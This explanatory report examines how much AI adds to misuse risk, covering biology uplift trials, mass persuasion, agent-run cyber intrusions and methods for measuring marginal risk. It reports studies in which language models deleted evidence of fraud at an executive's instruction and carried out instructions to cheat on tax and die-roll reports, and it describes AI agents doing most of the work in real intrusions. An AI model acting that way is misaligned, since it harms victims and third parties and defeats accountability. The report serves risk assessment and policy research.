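The closest earlier tool is the search engine. Suppose a beginner's homemade cheese keeps turning bitter. A search engine finds pages about bitter cheese, but he has to work out which of the listed causes applies to his. If he doesn't know that the amount of salt matters, he won't search for it. A chatbot can ask how much salt he used and explain the problem in words he knows.

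Sandbrink (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*, identifies the same differences. Unlike search engines, language models can combine knowledge from many sources, adapt it to non-experts and point out factors that the user didn't know to ask about. A human teacher can do this too, but a beginner would have to find and pay one, and perhaps explain why they wanted the lessons.

Sandbrink thinks AI could supply some kinds of tacit knowledge, even though such knowledge is hard to teach in words. He expects muscle memory, such as skill in handling laboratory equipment, to remain largely out of reach. Models might do better with small adjustments that people could describe but seldom write down, and with problems that need knowledge from several specialities. He adds that if an assistant makes a project look more achievable, more people may try it, which would increase the risk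 even if each person's chance of success stayed the same.

Sandbrink called the risks he described "largely speculative" and left open whether the models of 2023 were better for learning than search engines. One exercise he cited, with students who weren't scientists, had no comparison group using only the internet. Models also sometimes produced false information, which a beginner would have trouble noticing.

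### Wider access and a higher ceiling

Sandbrink distinguishes language models from biological design tools, AI systems trained on biological data to help scientists design proteins and other biological products. He thinks language models may give more people dangerous abilities that some specialists already have, while design tools may make possible worse harm than anyone can cause now.

He sets out four cases, all assuming that nobody adds safeguards. Without either kind of AI, most people can't get hold of dangerous biological agents, and only a few groups could cause large-scale harm. Language models alone would make existing capabilities available to more people. Design tools alone would make the most capable groups more dangerous. With both, more people could cause the greater harm that design tools make possible.

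A tutor would give beginners abilities that specialists already have, while a design tool might give specialists abilities that nobody had. Each claim needs its own evidence, because comparing novices with and without a chatbot can test whether abilities have spread to more people but reveals little about whether experts can do more than before. To test that, researchers would have to compare experts who use a design tool with experts who use the best older methods.

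The boundary was never sharp, and it has since become less so. Sandbrink thought that design tools might also lower barriers if their designs came to work without laboratory testing, and that language models might eventually design better than the specialized tools. According to *AI for Biologists* (2026), biologists increasingly use specialized models through agents that coordinate them. In *ReproBAIT*, Muthupandiyan (2026) found that coding agents could rebuild some published biological AI tools but did not clearly reproduce the most complex one tested. Language models are therefore supplying some of the expertise needed to use or build design tools, but they haven't made those tools redundant.

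### A persuader that talks to each of millions of people

Earlier campaigns could reach millions of people or talk with each one, but rarely both. An advertisement can reach a whole country, and a campaign can show different versions to different groups, but answering a viewer's objection takes someone like a canvasser, who can visit only one home at a time. Burtell and Woodside (2023) make this comparison in *Artificial Influence*, noting that a company can't have a celebrity film hundreds of personalized advertisements, and that door-knocking is costly and depends on volunteers. An AI system could hold a personal conversation with every member of a mass audience.

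Before language models, holding a million ten-minute conversations took about 167,000 hours of human work, or roughly a month for a thousand full-time canvassers. A rich campaign could manage that once, but a small group could not. Anyone who wanted to hide the campaign needed a thousand people to keep quiet. Talking to everyone again the next month required the same work again.

Burtell and Woodside also worry about speed and trust. Ideas usually spread slowly, from person to person, but a system that persuaded millions of people directly might change mass opinion before political institutions could react. They imagine a companion chatbot that asks its user about last night's debate and then casts doubt on one candidate. The nearest earlier equivalent is a friend with strong political views, which no campaign could provide to every voter.

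*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than professional canvassers and elite debaters, but only tied with coached debaters when held to human speed and message length. This suggests that AI's advantage comes from delivering more information in a conversation than people can. Whether that counts as a new ability or as extreme scale depends partly on how "new ability" is defined.

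The case that AI gives people new abilities is weaker in practice than in principle. Sceptics doubt that people would want persuasive conversations with AI outside a paid study, and *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) acknowledges that this question remains open. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* reports that the components of AI swarms are already emerging, but that nobody has shown that fully autonomous networks are in wide use.

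### An agent that carries out a whole project

A simple bot repeats steps that someone wrote in advance, so if a website changes its layout, the bot fails until a person repairs it. An agent can examine what went wrong and try something else. A plain chatbot can suggest what to try, but the user has to understand the advice well enough to follow it. With an agent, the user may only need to state a goal and check the result, so he can complete a project without understanding the individual steps.

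The best evidence that AI gives people abilities they lacked comes from computer intrusions. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In most of the intrusions, AI did or coordinated the work, while people chose the targets and reviewed what it had taken. Some operators may not have understood the systems they had entered. Anthropic concluded that sophistication has "stopped being a reliable signal" of who is behind an operation. For decades, according to CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds*, investigators had associated sophisticated intrusions with governments and crude ones with amateurs or petty criminals.

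An earlier analysis of 832 accounts banned for malicious cyber activity, Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), found that the least skilled users employed about 16 different techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. But the number of techniques doesn't measure damage, and the more dangerous users still stood out by how they organized the AI's work. The analysis therefore shows that the number of techniques has become a weaker sign of skill, but it doesn't show that skill no longer matters.

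Anthropic chose its September cases because they were notable and novel, not because they were typical. Some of the people who ran the smaller operations also had relevant training. Two were university students of computing and communications, one of whom had interned at a security company. Nobody knows how well they would have done without AI.

Hacking takes place entirely on computers and, more importantly, gives an agent quick feedback, since it can often find out within seconds whether a step succeeded. In doxxing, by contrast, a wrong name may look as convincing as the right one. Laboratory work can take weeks to give a result, and a propagandist may never learn whether a campaign changed anyone's mind. The September judgement is therefore much weaker evidence about harmful research or manipulation than about hacking.

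### A model's test score and a person's success

One objection applies to all three abilities: a model's test score doesn't show whether a person using the model would succeed in practice. Test questions are already well posed, but a beginner has to think of the question, include the details that matter, recognize a bad answer and act on a good one. Suppose a beginner asks a useful question 70% of the time, the model answers useful questions correctly 90% of the time, and the beginner carries out correct advice properly half the time. The beginner would then complete a step on the first try only about 32% of the time, and a project can have many steps.

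People who think the abilities are new can reply that the user may try again, and that a good tutor helps him ask better questions. An agent also leaves him fewer chances to fail, because it carries out the steps itself. On a task done entirely on a computer, the user can therefore do nearly as much as the model can. The objection is much stronger against claims about AI as a tutor, because the pupil still has to do the practical work, and about AI as a persuader, because researchers have tested it only on people who agreed to talk to it.

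### The comparison with hiring an expert

Sceptics can also point out that people could hire help before AI. A team of chemists, private detectives, publicists and programmers could do most of what the tutor, the persuader and the agent do. This is a good argument about governments, which already employ such people. It is weaker for someone who lacks the money or doesn't know whom to ask. Even a client who has the money and knows whom to ask has to trust the expert, who can refuse the job or report it.

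*Law-Following AI* (2025) uses the term "AI henchmen" for agents that would break the law whenever it served their users. Unlike a human accomplice, such an agent would have no reason to betray its user for a lighter sentence. Its user might also be able to erase its memory, leaving the police with less evidence. The argument concerns future agents that can do anything an expert can do at a computer, not those available in 2025.

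People who help with a harmful project sometimes expose it, as the freelancers who worked for the Russian propaganda outlets did. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026) found that the whistleblowers were employees of the organization responsible in at least 90% of cases. A project without employees would lack this safeguard. But research on whistleblowers can't show how many other employees kept quiet.

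Experiments provide more direct evidence on refusal. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, had people write instructions for someone else to report die rolls, with higher reports earning more money. They gave the instructions to other people and to four language models. In a second task, the people and models reported income for tax, and cheating reduced a donation to the Red Cross. Across the two tasks, people carried out roughly 25% to 40% of the instructions to cheat fully, even though refusing cost them money. The models carried out about 60% in the tax task and 95% in the die-roll task. Explicit prohibitions reduced the models' compliance most when they named the particular form of cheating, but a developer can't name every form of wrongdoing in advance.

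Köbis and colleagues also found that the way people delegate can make them less honest. About 95% of those who reported their own die rolls were honest, but only about 15% chose full accuracy when they could set a machine's goal on a dial running from accuracy to profit. The machine in that experiment was a simple program. When people wrote instructions for the die-roll task in ordinary language, they did not ask for clearly more cheating from AI than from other people. People seem to have been less honest with the dial because it let them ask for profit without asking for a lie, and an employer can do that with a human subordinate too.

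The wrongdoing in these tasks was minor, and models may behave differently when it is serious. Rivasseau (2026), in *I must delete the evidence*, gave 16 models the job of monitoring messages at a fictional company. The chief executive told each model to delete messages from an employee who had discovered fraud and was now injured and asking for help. The models deleted evidence in about two-thirds of 160 runs. Seven did so every time and four never did. One of those four, GPT-5.2, tried to get help in all ten of its runs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was another, although it had followed 98% of the instructions to cheat fully in the die-roll experiment. One scenario can't establish how often models refuse to help with serious crimes, but these results show that an AI system is not always a more obedient accomplice than a person.

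A model's developer can also report users to the authorities. Anthropic banned accounts connected to the operations it found and shared intelligence with the authorities where it thought this appropriate. Köbis and colleagues note that delegating to a machine may leave more evidence than delegating to a person. Secretly hiring an expert could therefore be safer for a criminal than using a chatbot whose developer monitors it. This protection disappears if the criminal runs an open-weight model on his own computer, where nobody else monitors its use.

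## How to measure what AI adds to a harm

People who hold these three views disagree about the size of AI's marginal risk. "Marginal" here means "added", as it does in economics, rather than "slight", so a marginal risk can be enormous.

### Six steps for assessing marginal risk

Kapoor and colleagues adapted their method from threat modelling, which computer security specialists use to work out who might attack a system and how. They wrote it for open-weight models, but the steps apply to any model. A mild example would be a small advocacy group that uses a model to write letters to state legislators in the names of invented constituents.

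1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources. Here it is a few activists who want a bill to look unpopular and can't afford writers. An intelligence service with the same plan would need a separate analysis.
2. Describe the existing risk. People faked public comments on a large scale in 2017, before language models were any use for it, but a few activists could write only so many different letters in an evening.
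3. Describe the existing defences. A legislator's staff can search for repeated wording and check whether each sender's address is in the district.
4. Look for evidence of marginal risk. Legislators in the earlier experiment answered GPT-3's emails nearly as often as students' emails, so a model can probably replace the missing writers. Searching for repeated wording would then catch fewer fakes, but checking addresses would work as well as before.
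5. Judge how easily people could defend against the added risk. Staff could telephone a sample of the senders, which would take a few hours and might annoy some real constituents.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions. This analysis assumes that legislators pay attention to the number of letters and that a reply means they believed the sender. A legislator may send a polite answer and vote as planned.

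How much the model adds in this example depends heavily on whether the office checks addresses, which testing how well the model writes would not show.

Kapoor and colleagues applied the steps to fake sexual images, where they found considerable marginal risk, and to automated searching for security flaws in software. In early 2024 they judged that open-weight models added little risk in the second case, because attackers already had automated tools and defenders could use the same models to find and fix flaws. Under the sixth step they recorded their assumptions that defenders would keep better access to the best tools, that defenders would invest in using those tools to update their security practices, and that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence. Kapoor and Narayanan have since admitted that they underestimated how quickly AI could improve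 at hacking, which puts the last assumption in doubt. Because they recorded that assumption, readers can see which part of the 2024 judgment to reconsider.

### Checking earlier studies against the steps

Kapoor and colleagues also picked one earlier study for each of seven kinds of misuse and checked it against the six steps. They found the analysis incomplete in six of the seven. Four studies gave no evidence of marginal risk, and two gave only some.

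For example, a study of whether open-weight models would give untrained people access to pandemic pathogens did not compare the models' information with what was already on the internet. Musser showed that a model makes propaganda cheaper to write, but did not consider whether anyone wanted the text. He also left out the cost of running accounts and avoiding moderators, which Kapoor and colleagues think is probably larger than the cost of writing.

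The one complete study, by Thiel, Stroebel and Portnoff, dealt with computer-generated images of child sexual abuse. They first found that realistic images of this kind made up less than 1% of the abuse material on the forums they examined. They then described existing laws and platform checks, traced most of the generated images to one family of open-weight models, and discussed why several possible defences would fall short.

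Kapoor and colleagues point out that an incomplete study isn't necessarily a flawed one. The six studies could not show on their own that open-weight models increase risk, but that doesn't mean the risk is low. With only one study per kind of misuse, the exercise also can't show how common these gaps are in the field.

The method's designers acknowledge other limits. The method covers only threats that someone has already thought of. It also doesn't weigh the benefits of releasing a model against the risks, so a completed analysis can't settle whether to release the model.

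### Attempts, success and severity

The six steps don't produce a number. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, define risk as the combination of how likely a harm is and how severe it would be. For misuse that people can attempt many times, one can write this as:

expected harm = attempts × chance of success × harm per success

People who emphasize that misuse takes less money and effort with AI mainly expect more attempts. Those who think AI gives people new abilities expect it to raise the chance of success or the harm each success causes. Sceptics can accept that AI greatly changes one of these factors but argue that another is close to zero, as when someone publishes a thousand articles that nobody reads.

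Two invented cases show how the factors combine. The first is a rare and severe harm, and the second is a common and minor one.

| Case | Attempts | Chance of success | Harm per success | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare and severe, without AI | 10 | 5% | 1,000,000 | 500,000 |
| Rare and severe, with AI | 10 | 7% | 1,000,000 | 700,000 |
| Common and minor, without AI | 1,000 | 50% | 0.1 | 50 |
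| Common and minor, with AI | 20,000 | 50% | 0.1 | 1,000 |

AI multiplies the expected harm by 1.4 in the first case and by 20 in the second, but it adds 200,000 units of harm in the first and only 950 in the second. To get the added harm, we subtract one from the multiplier and multiply the result by the starting harm, which gives 500,000 × 0.4 in the first case and 50 × 19 in the second. The starting harm in the second case is so low that attempts there would have to reach about 4 million before AI added as much harm as in the first.

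A report that some misuse has risen twentyfold means little without the starting level. Koessler and colleagues avoid this problem in their example of a risk limit, which caps the percentage-point rise in the likelihood of a stated amount of damage. This avoids overstating a large proportional rise in a tiny risk or understating a small proportional rise in a large one.

The ranking of these cases depends on how severe each harm is, so they don't prove that rare and severe harms always matter more. If each success in the second case did 1,000 units of harm, as exposing someone's home address might, the same rise in attempts would add 9.5 million units. People have no agreed way of converting a death, an exposed address and a misled voter into the same unit.

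The factors can also affect one another. If AI attracts beginners who would never have tried without it, the average chance of success may fall as attempts rise. If the extra attempts overwhelm a moderation team, the chance of success may rise. In either case, multiplying the old chance of success by the new number of attempts would give the wrong answer.

### The dispute over the baseline

The "without AI" rows are hard to fill in because researchers can compare a new model with no AI at all, internet search or the models people can already use, and this choice can completely change the result.

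Researchers usually measure uplift in dangerous fields by comparing a model with internet search, according to *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Search used to be a good stand-in for having no AI. Search engines now show AI-written answers above their results, so researchers who want an AI-free baseline have to exclude those answers. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* therefore defines a "pre-AI" baseline by date, for example as the technology of 2023. A "post-AI" baseline includes the most dangerous models already available.

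Princeton CITP (2024), the technology policy centre where Kapoor and Narayanan work, recommended that the baseline include already released models as well as existing technology such as search engines and Wikipedia, and that developers update the comparison as more capable models come out. It reasoned that if people can already get the same help from another model, holding back a new one protects nobody, and the effort would be better used to help the platforms and software makers that attackers target.

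The main objection is that the baseline moves. Suppose developers release five models in a row, each 10% riskier than the one before. Each developer can truthfully report a 10% increase, but the risk ends about 61% above where it started (1.1⁵ ≈ 1.61), a total nobody approved. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) warn in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that total risk could rise this way undetected, especially since developers don't share a baseline.

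*marginal risk is bs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes two further objections. A developer can make each increase in risk look acceptable by releasing smaller improvements more often. Increases also add up across companies, so if ten companies each raise the risk by 1% in a month, the total risk rises by about 10%.

Defenders of the released-model baseline can reply that refusing to release the sixth model would not undo the first five. This reply is strong if the earlier models are open-weight, but weaker if a company runs them on its own computers and could withdraw them. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, however, argues that because open-weight releases are permanent, their developers above all should not justify each one by comparing it with the last.

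A new model can add risk even when an equally dangerous one is already available. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, list conditions that would have to hold for total misuse risk to stay the same. People who want to misuse a model would have to know about the existing one, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using the two together. Someone who has only heard of the most famous chatbot may not know about the existing model, and using both models helps if they are good at different parts of the task.

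Much of this dispute arises because the two baselines suit different questions. Measuring what AI as a whole has added to a harm, and so judging whether the harm is distinctive to AI, requires a comparison with a world without AI. Deciding whether to release a particular model also requires knowing what it would add to the harm possible with models already available. The second comparison is reasonable as long as someone also keeps track of the total that AI has added.

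Some industries set a limit on absolute risk. US aviation rules, for instance, require that failures which would prevent a safe flight and landing have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. Williams and colleagues explain that this is difficult for AI because catastrophes are rare and depend on circumstances, so there is little data to calculate absolute risk from. Comparing a model with something else is easier, which helps explain why AI companies increasingly rely on marginal risk in their rules.

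### What each kind of evidence can show

*The PPOu Framework* (Goldstein and Sastry, 2024) divides research on misuse into three stages. Researchers first ask whether a system can do the harmful thing (plausibility), then how well it does it (performance), and finally whether people use it that way (observed use). The evidence comes mainly from model tests, experiments and incident records, and expert estimates fill some of the gaps.

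Model tests are the quickest method, and developers can run them before anyone outside the company has access. In red-teaming, testers pose as hostile users and try to get the model to help. One success shows that the model can do the task, but a failure is weaker evidence that it can't, because better instructions, extra training or added tools may bring out an ability the testers missed. Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions, cost little to run and are easy to repeat on other models. But the answers may have been in the model's training data, or the model may score well by exploiting a quirk of the test, such as the right answer usually being the longest. Even a top score earned without these shortcuts doesn't show how often a user would succeed or how many people would try.

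A randomized trial gives better evidence about the chance of success. Researchers randomly assign some people to use AI and others to use the baseline, so they can attribute a difference in results to the AI. The student exercise that Sandbrink cited had no such comparison, but it still attracted policymakers' attention. Goldstein and Sastry report that later studies with a comparison gave "a messier picture of the threat".

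Ethics limits what a trial can test. Researchers can't give a new model to a Russian propaganda organization or let volunteers complete a weapon. They have to use harmless tasks and ordinary participants, who may be less motivated than real attackers or give up sooner. A trial also can't show how many people would attempt a harm on their own, because the researchers ask every participant to try.

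Small trials can also miss important effects. By the standard formula, researchers would need roughly 2,200 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in success from 5% to 7%, as in the invented severe case. A trial with 50 in each group would probably miss it. A finding of "no significant difference" in a small trial therefore doesn't rule out an increase that would matter a great deal if the harm were severe enough.

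Incident records, such as company reports of banned accounts and journalists' investigations, are direct evidence of what people do. They can correct wrong guesses about who the dangerous users are. Goldstein and Sastry recall that in the 1980s US government analysts feared that publishing encryption code would help the Soviets break into American networks, but the problem that emerged was criminals using encryption to hide from the police.

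Records of misuse cover only the cases that somebody noticed. If skilled people hide their use of AI better than clumsy ones do, the records will make misuse look clumsier than it is, and collecting more cases of the same kind won't correct this. A record can also show that an attacker used AI without showing that he needed it, since we can't observe what the same attacker would have done without it.

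Records are much more useful for common harms than for rare ones. In the invented minor case, successes rise from 500 to 10,000, which would be hard to overlook if platforms counted them. In the severe case, the chance that all ten attempts fail is 60% without AI and 48% with it. A period without a disaster would therefore be very weak evidence that AI had added nothing.

Researchers ask experts when tests, trials and records don't provide enough evidence. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) did this for nine kinds of cyberattack in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. Their version of the formula splits attempts into the number of attackers and the number of attempts each makes per year. For the baseline, with little or no AI, they relied on security data, past cases and expert review. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), a companion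 paper, describes relying heavily on base rates, which are how often similar events happened in the past.

Nine security experts then estimated how each factor in one of the scenarios would change as AI systems scored higher on two hacking benchmarks. They gave ranges as well as single figures, discussed their disagreements and estimated again. For the other scenarios, Murray and colleagues experimented with language models acting as experts. A computer repeatedly drew values from the ranges and multiplied them to produce a spread of possible totals for each scenario.

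In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI of 2025 raised the estimated harm above the baseline. No single factor accounted for most of the increase across the scenarios, so the estimates support both the view that AI makes attacks more numerous and the view that it makes attackers more capable. But the estimates are built on other estimates, and Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers. The simulated experts also tended to predict less added risk than the human experts, and with more confidence.

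Experts have a poor record on questions like these. Goldstein and Sastry cite a review of 400 long-term forecasts from 16 papers, most of which had a success rate below 50%. They also note that some expert forecasts of AI's progress on a mathematics benchmark were far too low.

The human experts in the cyberattack study disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about chances of success. This is partly because a probability can't exceed 100%, while the number of attackers has no such limit. Even so, the disagreement makes expert estimates least dependable for harms that depend mainly on volume. It also helps show what research to do next. If two experts agree about a beginner's chance of success but differ tenfold about how many beginners would try, another trial won't bring them closer, but a good count of real attempts might.

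## Harmful research: is knowledge what holds people back?

Sceptics argue that a lack of laboratory skill, materials and equipment, more than missing knowledge, stops most people from making a biological weapon. Since 2024 researchers have tested how much AI helps with knowledge and skill, first by having people write plans and later by giving beginners harmless tasks in a laboratory.

### Trials of written plans

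*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) reports one of the first trials with a comparison group, run by the American research institute RAND. Thirty-six people of mixed expertise planned a hypothetical attack in teams. Some teams used only the internet, and others could also use one of two language models. Teams with one model scored slightly worse than the internet-only teams and teams with the other scored slightly better, but chance could explain both differences. Even the plans written with AI had flaws that made success very unlikely. The participants used public versions of the models, which refused some requests, so the trial could not show how much a model that refused nothing would have helped.

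OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) compared people using the internet alone with people using the internet and GPT-4. Fifty biologists with doctorates and 50 students with some training did written tasks, and graders marked the answers out of ten. GPT-4 raised the experts' average accuracy by 0.88 points and the students' by 0.25. Neither gain was statistically significant, so chance alone could fairly easily have produced either one. The larger gain for experts is therefore only weak evidence that people who already know the field benefit more from a model.

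Both trials were small because biologists are expensive to recruit, the tasks take hours, and other specialists have to grade every answer. With 25 people in each group, a trial has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the average AI user outscores roughly four-fifths of the comparison group. The 2024 results are good evidence that the models of that time gave no large benefit, but the trials could easily have missed a moderate one.

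Anthropic ran an even smaller trial before it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources, and another could also use Claude with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) describes the result as notable uplift and says it contributed to the stricter safeguards that Anthropic applied to the model. Anthropic's *System card* (2025), which reports the company's tests of the model, says only that Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4 gave the level of help that called for those safeguards.

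Failing to rule out a danger is a reasonable ground for precaution, but it is much weaker than showing the danger exists. In a group of eight, one unusually able person can shift the average noticeably.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

By early 2025 models did extremely well on written biology tests. OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models. *Biological risk and the AI capability shift* (2026), a commentary on that year's International AI Safety Report, took this score as a sign that models could provide the hands-on knowledge that used to require years of laboratory experience. But nobody knew whether a beginner could use a model's answers in a laboratory.

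*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this directly. The research group Active Site ran the trial, the largest public one of its kind, in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. The 153 participants had little laboratory experience, but most were undergraduates and half came from biological fields, so they were not a cross-section of the public.

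All 153 participants first had four hours of training in how to use language models. A statistician then randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology requests. The other 76 had only the internet, and Hong and colleagues blocked their access to AI tools, including AI-written search answers.

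Over eight weeks, participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions. They worked on five harmless tasks that together stood in for demanding laboratory work people could misuse. They received goals but no instructions, could not ask another person for help, and could try each task as often as they liked. The staff who judged the results did not know which group had produced them.

Hong and colleagues chose completion of the three core tasks as their main measure in advance. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

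The AI group had the higher success rate on four of the five individual tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant when all participants were counted. The clearest gap was on a task that 69% of the AI group and 55% of the internet group completed. Among people who attended nearly every session, the gap widened to 80% against 63% and became significant. This is weaker evidence than the comparison of all participants, because the people who stay to the end of an eight-week trial may differ between the groups in ways that random assignment no longer balances.

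An earlier, much smaller trial had suggested the same. In Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues' *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory who had never worked in a biology laboratory attempted a practical task using either AI or the internet alone. The AI users did somewhat better, but the difference was not significant. Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that skill, not knowledge, is often the main barrier.

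### What nine successes can and cannot show

Only nine people in the Hong trial completed the core tasks, far too few to measure the effect of AI precisely. The 95% confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, runs from beginners being about a quarter as likely to succeed with AI as without it to being 2.6 times as likely.

Fewer participants succeeded than Hong and colleagues had planned for. They chose the trial's size assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would succeed. Specialists and experienced forecasters, asked separately, predicted 12% and 27%. At the internet group's actual success rate of 6.6%, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, a rise to about 12% that many people would consider alarming.

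Hong and colleagues then combined all five tasks in one statistical model that accounted for differences in task difficulty and people's ability. They estimated that AI makes success at a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. If 10% of beginners could complete a task with the internet, the best estimate is that 14% could do it with AI, though the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 26%. They put the probability that AI helps at all at 85.5%.

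Hong and colleagues chose this analysis after the main one, so it deserves less weight, although several alternative models gave broadly similar answers. Its most useful result may be its upper limit, which implies that the language models of mid-2025 probably did not triple an average beginner's chance of success at a typical task, as some of the fears would have required. A 1.4-fold rise, like the one in the earlier example of a rare and severe harm, is still possible.

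The AI group also got further before failing. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps in total. For 21 of these, the share of people who got that far was higher in the AI group. They estimated an 81% to 96% probability, depending on the task, that AI helped people progress. The count of 21 overstates the strength of the evidence because the steps are not independent. Someone who gives up early in a task also fails to reach all its later steps.

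Hong and colleagues suggest that people who get further may be more likely to finish eventually. With a few more months, the AI group might have pulled ahead, or both groups might have got stuck at the same place. The trial ended after eight weeks, so it can't show which would have happened, and a determined person would have no such deadline. But the trial also left out several obstacles that an attacker would face. Participants worked in a fully equipped laboratory with the supplies already there, some tasks were simpler than their real equivalents, and nobody had to join the tasks into one project.

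### Why written tasks give a different answer

Zhang and colleagues published a second study of novices in the same month, and its results appear to show the opposite. The 57 participants worked at a computer on eight sets of difficult biology problems, spending up to 13 hours on the longest. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% range 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four sets with expert scores, novices with AI also beat experts who had only the internet.

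The comparison with experts may make the novices look better than they were, because the experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question while the novices had ample time. The study was also not fully randomized, since ten of the participants alternated between working with and without AI instead of being assigned by chance. But even the lower end of the range is a large effect, and these weaknesses are unlikely to explain all of it.

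The two studies must disagree mostly because their tasks and participants differed, since both used models from the first half of 2025. A novice can complete a written task by copying the model's answer without understanding it, but has to carry out laboratory work in person. On the written tasks, the models often scored higher alone than the novices who were using them, so the novices' contributions sometimes lowered the score.

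A written test also gives credit for each right answer, whereas a project fails if any one stage fails. Suppose a project has five stages, and a beginner has a 90% chance of getting through each of the first four but only a 10% chance of getting through the last. About 6.6% of beginners will finish. With an assistant that made the first four stages certain, beginners would do very well on a test of those stages, but the share who finish would rise only to 10%. If the assistant instead raised the chance of success at every stage from 60% to 70%, the share who finish would more than double, from about 8% to 17%. We can therefore tell little about how many people will finish from a model's average help, unless we also know whether it helps at the hardest stage.

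Mistakes also have worse consequences in a laboratory. A wrong answer on a test loses one mark, but wrong advice at the bench can waste days, and a beginner can't easily tell whether the advice was bad or he followed it badly. The participants' opinions fit this. Between the second and the eighth week, people using AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single AI model, which makes sense if they partly needed to watch someone do the work.

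### Unpractised hands or bad advice

SecureBio and RAND went back to the chat transcripts and notebooks of participants in the Hong trial. In November, *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reported that the models had often given incorrect advice. This challenges the conclusion many people drew from the trial, that tacit skill protects the public because models can explain laboratory work but explanation isn't enough.

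This changes how we should interpret the failures. According to the original records for one task, 56 people with AI began the hands-on work with a workable plan, and 12 of them (21%) succeeded. Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 of the 56 had used a workable plan in their last attempt. If all 12 successes came from these 29, their success rate was 41%. People with a workable plan may also have been more careful or more able, so we can't assume that 41% of the others would have succeeded with better advice. But many of the others never really tested their hands-on skill, because their plan could not work.

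In that task, then, people did lack the knowledge they needed, and the models of mid-2025 failed to supply it. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the consequential mistakes and answer badly worded questions better. They conclude that a new trial could find greater uplift. So far this shows only that the advice has improved, and a beginner might still misunderstand it or carry it out badly.

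Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, argue that biosecurity professionals rely too much on people's lack of laboratory experience to prevent misuse. In their view, "tacit knowledge" has come to mean any kind of know-how, and the simplest kinds of misuse would need only basic skills. They base this on about 60 years of laboratory experience between them and their colleagues, not on an experiment.

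The Hong trial offers them some support. Hong and colleagues expected one of the tasks to be hard because people normally learn it from a mentor, yet more than half of the internet group taught themselves. If videos and web pages are enough to teach a practical skill, the skill is a poor barrier, but AI also adds less to what people could already learn.

Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, thinks automated laboratories could reduce the practical expertise that their users need. Scientists at Shanghai Jiao Tong University have built one in which AI agents turn requests in ordinary language into experiments and run the equipment. Turner notes that people had to build this laboratory, keep it supplied and step in when equipment failed, and that its makers did not test whether novices could use it for dangerous work. For now, the laboratory still depends on practical skill,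 which its staff supply instead of the user.

### Tests of newer models

No laboratory trial like Hong and colleagues' appears to have tested novices with the models of late 2026. Since that trial, developers have mostly published results from written exercises and ratings by experts, and these concern trained scientists more than beginners.

In these exercises, AI clearly helps trained people. Anthropic found in 2025 that Claude Opus 4.5 roughly doubled PhD biologists' scores on a written virology task, compared with using the internet alone. The system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic published in April 2026, includes two more trials of written work. In the virology trial, people using the new model made an average of 4.3 critical errors, against 6.6 for people using Opus 4.6, according to *Section 2*, a summary of the card's results. Even the best plans were not fully viable.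 By June, Anthropic thought that Claude Mythos 5 without its safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, though it said its judgement about the most serious kind of help was much less clear than before.

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes an exercise that bears on whether AI can replace specialist training. Five biologists with doctorates, each paired with someone skilled in using language models, had 16 hours to work out a defence against an imaginary agricultural disease. Two of the five teams included specialists in the field. The specialist teams scored slightly higher, but the graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of team apart, and the best team without a specialist beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Seven of nine participants thought they could not have completed the task without the model.

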